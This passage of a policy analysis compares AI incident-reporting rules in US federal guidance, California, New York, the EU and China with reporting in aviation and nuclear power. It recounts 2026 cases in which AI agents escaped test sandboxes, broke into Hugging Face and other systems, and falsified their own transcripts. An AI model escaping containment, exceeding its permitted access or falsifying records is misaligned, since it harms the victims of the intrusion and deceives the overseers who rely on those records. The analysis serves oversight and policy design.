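A near-miss requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so the definition could cover many events. The guidance tells developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If so, almost any misconfiguration in a running test creates a foreseeable risk. Developers will need some way to separate near-misses worth reporting to officials from routine faults.

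The agencies expect each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could classify the same event differently, and the one with the stricter scale would appear to have more incidents.

Under Practice 8, a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response. According to National Law Review, it should also share lessons with the other businesses involved, including the firms that provide evaluations and infrastructure. Sharing lessons would have mattered in Anthropic's July cases, where the company and its testing contractor had misunderstood each other about internet access. Under an earlier practice, developers should set up a channel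 for outsiders to report agents they see misbehaving.

Under Practice 9, a developer should first make any report the law requires, such as a cybersecurity report to CISA, and then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. This gives officials part of the explanation they need to warn other developers. Following the practice could mean contacting three agencies about a single event.

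According to The Vanguard USA, the timing for practice 10 is "as early as feasible," where it is appropriate to share details with the public. Neither this account nor the National Law Review's gives a deadline in hours or days for telling the government. Wording like this leaves room for delays like OpenAI's in the Medicare case.

These practices might have made the most difference before the attack on Hugging Face, had OpenAI followed them in the spring of 2026. In late May, an internal team saw unauthorised internet access that arguably met the definition of a control incident. If someone at OpenAI had recognised its importance, a voluntary report would have given CAISSI and the NSA about six weeks' notice that the company's containment was failing.

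Ignoring the guidance is not itself illegal. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This could put more pressure on developers than a request from an agency, but it could also make their reports more guarded. The lawyers note that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court, and they advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

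Parnes criticises the guidance from the victims' point of view. The organisations that agents reached in 2026 were not training or testing agents at the time, so they are outside the document's stated audience. He is right that the document gives them little help in detecting an intruding agent or preserving evidence. Practice 8 would still help them, because a developer that followed it would tell them what had happened, but only if the developer noticed the event.

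The agencies also have no common format for reports yet. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, consistent terms for classifying them and coordinated ways to share information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST is considering an update of its main incident-response guide that would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, with a possible second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines.

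Ordinary cybersecurity reporting is more developed. CISA revised its incident form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports are urgent, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the new version asks for detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue is suited to describing how an agent got into a system, but it has no obvious place for the agent's instructions, its written reasoning or the design of the test, which would explain why the agent tried.

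### Which parts of a process are missing

The table scores each channel as a route for reports to a government, using the six parts of a standard process. "Partly" means the published terms leave an important point open, and "unknown" means public descriptions do not give enough information to judge. The most consistent gap is timing, since no channel has a known deadline for telling a government about an incident. The key practices score best on triggers and recipients. The testing agreements are the only channel in which officials are known to have given developers useful findings in return.

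| Channel | Trigger | Clock | Form | Recipient | Protection | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's clause, 2025 wording | Yes: a model needs more than ASL-2 protections | No | No | Partly: an unnamed US government body | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's clause, version 3.0 | Partly: Google must judge the risk material and unmitigated | No | No | Partly: unnamed authorities | No | No |
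| OpenAI, Meta and xAI frameworks, as of 2025 | No clause found | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Partly: three categories, none specific to control incidents | Unknown | Unknown | No: other companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISSI and UK testing | Partly: a new model, not an incident | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: the two institutes | Unknown | Partly: testers share their findings |
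| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Partly: covered models before release | Partly: up to 30 days' access, no deadline for incidents | Unknown | Partly: the federal government | Unknown | Partly: a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No: the company's own board | No | No: the company fixes its own faults |
| Key practices of October 2026 | Partly: defined events, but developers set the severity scale | No known deadline | Partly: what the agent did and why, in no common format | Yes: CAISSI and the NSA | Unknown; silent on legal privilege | Unknown |

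## What the law already requires developers to report

Unlike the voluntary channels, several laws set deadlines for reporting to a government, but they cover far fewer events than the federal guidance of October 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union and China also impose reporting duties. US federal law has no equivalent. According to a September 2026 explainer from the news outlet CNA, a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

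### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. The definition that the California Legislature enacted has four kinds of critical safety incident:

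- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

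A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

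Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If an intruder downloads the weights of an unreleased model, the developer does not have to report the theft to California unless it leads to an injury. A test result also does not count as an incident under the law, so a developer that discovers its model can take over water plants does not have to file an incident report.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee, written before the bill became law, described the 15 days as running from the incident itself. Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police,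 so a 15-day period counted from the incident would have ended before the company knew about it. Counting from discovery avoids this problem but puts no pressure on companies to notice incidents sooner.

A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Follow-up reports are optional, as the legal research institute LawAI points out in its recommendations for amending SB 53, which appear alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The Act does not let Cal OES order a technical investigation. The state may pass a report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers whose models might have the same fault.

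California can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident but faces no penalty under the Act if it fails to report it.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or at another reasonable interval that the developer specifies in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries could reveal a dangerous capability before any harm occurs, but they cover only the assessments the company has chosen to carry out.

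New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's deadline is shorter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

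The reporting section of SB 53 also allows a federal process to replace the state one. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard would violate California law. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that carries no penalty of its own.

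### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must report "relevant information about serious incidents", along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline is "without undue delay", with no set number of days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

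The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, supplies the numbers. A signatory's time starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
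- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, reports should cover the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the company's response and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. This would give officials much of the explanation that a Californian report can omit.

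The weak point is the Act's definition of a serious incident. LawAI explains that legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition lists death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but neither binds a court.

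The table leaves out Illinois, which shares the definition in the first two columns.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large AI developers | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | A serious incident; the Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
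| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for Code signatories |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The state, with a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
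| Content | Date, reason, short description, internal use or not | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Under the Code: events, harm, response, root cause |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

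### China

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, mainly cover content and misuse. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service for something illegal, it must restrict or cut off the customer's access, keep records and report the misuse. California's law has no comparable duty for misuse unless the harm reaches its catastrophic threshold.

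The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during internal testing.

China's general cybersecurity rules set much shorter deadlines. Under reporting measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident in the "relatively major" class or above within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four. An incident's class depends on its damage to networks, data and the public, so the rules could cover a large break-in at a Chinese AI company but not a worrying result from a biology test of an AI model.

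### General US rules

Listed companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule concerns attacks that endanger a company's own systems or information, so it fits poorly when the company's agent attacks somebody else. Such an attack might also be immaterial to investors in a large developer, even if it was serious for the company whose systems the agent entered.

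All 50 US states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain personal information. These laws can apply to an AI company or to the organisation whose systems its agent entered. That organisation may have a legal duty to notify its customers but not know about the breach until the developer tells it. If the database that Claude reached during Anthropic's tests held protected personal information, its owner may have needed to hear from Anthropic to meet that duty.

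The CNA explainer also describes powers to punish conduct after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards, and the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. A company might report early hoping to avoid such a case, but neither power comes with rules on when to report or to whom.

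### The Hugging Face breach under state law

Of the two state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Because both laws use the same definition, the same analysis would apply to a similar breach in New York after 1 January 2027.

Arnold and Llerena rule out the categories that require harm, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves deception, which applies only if every condition is met.

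One condition is that the system was a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the incident exceeds this threshold. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the incident could still qualify if that model exceeds it.

The statute also requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They certainly got past the controls, since the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. In July it was less clear whether they had deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have just used every available means to solve the task, and public reports did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more plausible. According to LawAI,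 some agents falsified their own transcripts, which staff rely on to see what an agent did. OpenAI could still argue that its agents were pursuing a test score and were not trying to mislead staff, and the statute does not define deception.

The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not help OpenAI. Its evaluation measured hacking skill in a closed environment, so the model was supposed to break through barriers only inside the exercise. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that the company had planned for an attack on a real business.

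The hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that finds an unknown software flaw, escapes through it and attacks a company has shown skills that could do great damage elsewhere. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability increase the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and that this breach, with limited losses and no injuries, fell far short of the mass harm described in the statute. The law sets no baseline for measuring an increase. The developer makes the initial judgement and has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk has not changed.

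OpenAI therefore probably had a defensible case for not reporting, though the falsified transcripts make that case weaker than it looked in July. LawAI reports that California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like this one.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so if the law applied, it would have had until 4 August to report. The account it published on 21 July already went beyond the short description California requires. The lack of a report on the earlier evidence mattered more. After agents took administrator control of internal software on 5 July, OpenAI would have owed the state a report only if it found both deception and increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare, visa and police-tip cases are even harder to fit into the definition, because they caused no physical injury and there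 is no public evidence that the models deceived their developers.

### The same breach under EU rules

The EU definition, read literally, does not clearly cover the breach either. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI finds no public evidence of a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. "Property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

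The Commission interprets "serious breach" more broadly. Its guidelines give as examples cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model, which means copying its weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that the prefix "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, also covers breaches to which a model led "directly or indirectly". On this reading, OpenAI had five days to submit an initial report after learning of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the report was due by 25 July.

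The Act may also not have applied at all, because its duties generally cover models on the EU market and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the wider incident began but two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural ground for a report, which would also have to describe the internal model because leaving out the main attacker would omit relevant information.

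If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how this rule applies to a model that leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The escape had real victims, which is a good reason to deny the exemption, but no court has decided the question.

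The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report in July, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August.

### The White House demand of 9 October

The Super Intelligence Force issued its demand on the day Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents. It told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force's leaders wrote, calling it a national security obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

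The demand leaves most of the reporting process undefined. It does not define an incident, so a developer cannot tell whether a contained escape or a near-miss counts. It also does not state what event "immediately" is counted from. The task force told Anthropic to be transparent with the affected organisations and the public, but did not name an office or form for reports from other companies. Curi and colleagues also point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

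The statement cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the White House Accord they signed ten days earlier. The Accord is voluntary, and the published summary of its terms does not include reporting to a government. The federal government can investigate a company whose agent misuses a government website, but that power does not by itself require companies to report every incident that happens elsewhere.

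Later statements by other officials suggest that the statement of 9 October did not create a legal duty to report. The federal key practices of 16 October call only for voluntary reports. The next day Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said the visa applications were one reason it was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force would have had less reason to consider this if reporting were already compulsory.

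The task force gave the job of designing a reporting system to Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which Stan says started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan also cites a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

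An earlier White House plan had a similar gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the administration's confidential AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier, was such an incident.

Michael has said that existing laws are "more than sufficient" for AI companies, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). He said the government could put pressure on companies through Justice Department enforcement and through export controls on those that do not cooperate. He claimed that the government had placed Anthropic under export controls two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model that officials considered compromised. Infobae notes that his account has not been independently confirmed.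 If it is accurate, the government can act quickly against a company that defies it, but other companies still could not learn from this case which events to report.

On 4 November Michael promised that "in the next week or two" the task force would publish a list of the laws and regulations that apply to AI companies, The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported. The list could have identified a legal basis for the October demand, but there was no public sign of the list by early December.

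The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's plans to coordinate investigations, set enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures. The guidance could eventually reward companies that report promptly, although the founding memorandum does not list a reporting procedure among the task force's tasks.

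Officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The article gives no deadline, form or recipient for incident reports. Nearly two months after the government called reporting compulsory, it had not published a written procedure, legal basis or penalty.

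### Reports filed so far

According to LawAI, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, though the company's first public accounts did not mention a report. LawAI does not give the date, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit.

The European Commission has also confirmed that OpenAI filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the incident. OpenAI had an official template to follow, which the Commission published in November 2025 for such reports.

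In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not send the AI Office a report on the incident, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the office. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain these differences. A company that reads the definition narrowly can leave out an event that another company, or the same company a few months later, would report.

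There is no public record of a critical safety incident report under the US state laws. California may have received reports that are not public, because SB 53 exempts individual reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary could show whether developers have reported anything, but it does not have to identify the companies or describe any incident in enough detail for other developers to learn from it.

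## How aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research report danger

AI reporting laws are new and have produced few public reports. US aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research have had compulsory reporting for decades, and aviation and nuclear power also have large confidential channels for less serious events. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) models its proposed AI regime on all three fields because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people in a short time.

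Rules from these fields may not work for AI, even though the stakes are similar. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Their most advanced models are secret, and they don't need a government licence to train them. There is also no agreed measure of failure. Anyone can check whether a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude, but AI developers set their own criteria for when an agent's actions count as an incident.

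| Area | What people must report | Deadline | Recipient | Voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately; a written report on an accident within 10 days | National Transportation Safety Board | Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA |
| Nuclear power | Emergencies and defined plant events | 1, 4 or 8 hours; a written report on most events within 60 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | INPO, an industry body |
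| Listed pathogens | Theft, loss or release | Immediately; a written form within 7 days | Health or agriculture department | None on the scale of aviation's |
| Federally funded research with dangerous results | Work that may meet the government's definition of dangerous | 24 hours | The agency funding the work | Laboratories without federal money may adopt similar oversight |

### Accidents and serious incidents in aviation

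US federal regulations require the operator of an aircraft to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" (eCFR, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*). The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also report certain incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or an airliner landing on a taxiway.

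Some of these compulsory reports concern near-misses. A report is due if a plane's collision-avoidance system calls for a manoeuvre that is necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision, or if an airliner's runway incursion forces a second crew to take immediate corrective action. The regulations define "incident" much more broadly, as anything that "affects or could affect" safe operation, but only the listed events require immediate notice. AI rules could likewise use a broad definition for voluntary reports and a short list of observable events for compulsory ones.

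The first notice must cover nine points, including the time, the place and the number of people hurt, but only "if available". An operator therefore cannot justify a delay by saying it is still gathering facts, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its delay after its agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks.

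The operator must also preserve the wreckage, recordings and internal documents until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. A similar duty would suit AI well because it would prevent the routine deletion of a developer's prompts, agent transcripts and network logs after an incident. The organisation whose systems the agent entered would still need a quick warning so that it could save its own logs.

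Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, credit transport's investigation boards with finding root causes, which then inform safety measures. They say healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports, by contrast, left incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend an independent board for AI similar to those in transport. Such a board would need access to secret models and training records, whereas an air accident investigator usually examines a type of aircraft that the regulator has already certified.

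### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such details to other airlines. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, says instead that United did report the incident, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not know what to do with the information. If AOPA is right, the problem was that the FAA had no procedure for using the report.

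The FAA created a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. NASA manages the system, while the FAA provides funding and protection from penalties (NASA, 2021).

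FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* set out how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form online or on paper. A strip on the form holds the person's name and contact details. Organisations can also send copies of reports from their internal systems.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They refer reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
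3. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, staff remove the identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that can act on it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then deletes details that could identify anyone and returns the time-stamped strip to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
5. Reports chosen for full analysis enter a public database without names, and NASA destroys the originals.

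NASA can ask the reporter questions before it removes the information that could identify that person. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The FAA undertakes not to request the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It can still act on a violation that it learns about in another way. In that case it may record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

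- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A "should have known" standard could also be useful in AI reporting. Under it, OpenAI's reporting period might have begun on 27 June 2026, when its monitoring tool raised an alarm, more than three weeks before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

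By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In its early days it averaged around 400 reports a month. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026.

Some of the alerts have led to specific changes, though ASRS could not order them. In 2023 NASA sent a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but acknowledged that pilots might struggle to see the markings in bad weather. The airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so pilots would not mistake the pavement for an active area. After another alert, the FAA admitted that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and promised a correction.

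NASA also says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars flight crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. The overall effect of ASRS on safety is harder to establish, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

The reports are also limited as evidence. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify them. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based only on the number of reports, because they are not a representative sample. The reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, since a rise in their number might reflect more danger or just more people reporting.

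### What aviation reporting offers AI

ASRS's division of roles would transfer easily to AI. An agency without enforcement powers could receive voluntary reports, remove sensitive details and warn other developers. NASA already runs a similar system for railways, so the method is not limited to aviation. AI developers could also adopt the practice of copying reports automatically from internal systems, so employees would fill in one form instead of two.

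Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for flight crews. Thousands of flights use the same airports, procedures and types of aircraft, so a report about a confusing chart could come from almost any crew. A report that an AI agent escaped through an unusual piece of internal software might identify its developer immediately. Removing the technical details could protect the company, but other developers need those details to check their own systems.

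The protection from penalties would need to change as well. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, so its promise not to do so gives pilots a reason to report. AI engineers have no comparable licence and may fear their employer more than a regulator. A reporting system for engineers would need to address dismissal and confidentiality agreements, while one for companies would need to address fines and lawsuits.

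Because the products are secret, AI analysts would also need more help from whoever filed the report. An experienced pilot at NASA can picture an approach to Dulles from a few lines of text, but an outside AI expert may not know what tools an unreleased model had or what its instructions allowed.

### Deadlines at nuclear power plants

Operators of US nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of serious events within one, four or eight hours. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* contains the rules as of July 2026. The list below gives the main triggers. In it, "technical specifications" are the operating limits in a plant's licence.

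- **One hour:** the operator declares an emergency, or departs from the technical specifications in order to protect the public.
- **Four hours:** the technical specifications require a shutdown, an emergency cooling system injects water or should have done so, or the operator plans a news release about an event related to health, safety or the environment.
- **Eight hours:** the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or a fault could have prevented an essential safety function, such as shutting down the reactor.

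In an emergency, the operator first contacts state or local agencies and then immediately calls the NRC. During any reportable event, the operator must report worsening conditions, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must also keep a line open if the NRC asks.

Under section 50.73 of the same regulations, the operator has 60 days from discovery to submit a full written account of most of these events, called a licensee event report, with their causes and the corrective action. Officials who need to respond that day therefore do not have to wait for an investigation.

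The NRC says it requires immediate reports because it may need to act to protect the public or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. Its *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) removed triggers that had proved less useful, to reduce reports of events with little or no safety significance.

The nuclear deadlines may change again, so anyone copying them should check the current text. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the NRC expected to finish overhauling its rules by 23 November 2026, as an executive order required.

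### What nuclear triggers offer AI

Under the federal key practices of October 2026, almost any misconfiguration in a running AI test could count as a near-miss. The nuclear rule for failed components is narrower. Operators need not report a failed component under the safety-function trigger if redundant equipment in the same system was available to perform the same function. A similar rule for AI developers could require them to report a failed barrier only if no other working barrier stood between the agent and the outside world.

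A nuclear plant does not have to report that its safety systems activated if this was part of a planned test sequence. It must report any other activation, even one that happens during a test. A similar rule for AI would not require anyone to decide whether an agent had been deceptive. A developer would not have to report an agent that breaks into a practice server on instruction, but would have to report one that leaves the practice network.

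The news-release trigger would add little work for AI developers, because a company that is ready to tell the public about a safety incident is also ready to tell the government. It would have required OpenAI to notify an agency around the time of its July announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI would not have had to give notice in May, when the warning signs began, because it had no announcement planned.

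The shortest deadlines would be harder to copy. Several nuclear reporting deadlines are counted from the event, which is reasonable because operators watch a reactor day and night. AI developers can take weeks or months to notice an event, so their deadlines would have to be counted from discovery, with separate requirements for monitoring.

The nuclear rules also depend on licences. Each plant has technical specifications that set limits approved by the NRC, so the operator and the regulator can both recognise a breach. AI developers write their own limits. They could partly make up for the lack of approved ones by recording, before each test, which systems an agent may reach and what it may do there. A reviewer could then compare the agent's logs with that record, although the developer could still choose loose limits.

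### INPO and confidential reporting among rivals

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, in which a Pennsylvania reactor partly melted, also followed a missed warning. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. Operators there misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. The operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of this mistake when the same type of valve stuck open at their plant, and they repeated it.

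US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO collects reports of operating problems and circulates the lessons. Its evaluation teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, also visit each plant and report their findings privately to the plant's managers.

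Operators have good reasons to speak openly to these teams. Team members understand the work and do not impose fines, and INPO does not publish its evaluations. The companies also share a risk, since an accident at one plant can turn the public and the NRC against all of them. INPO also has some leverage over weak performers, because other chief executives learn a plant's scores and the industry's insurer takes them into account.

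A federal appeals court upheld this confidentiality in 1992. INPO had given the NRC some of its reports on condition that they stayed private, and a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them. The court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not customarily release them to the public.

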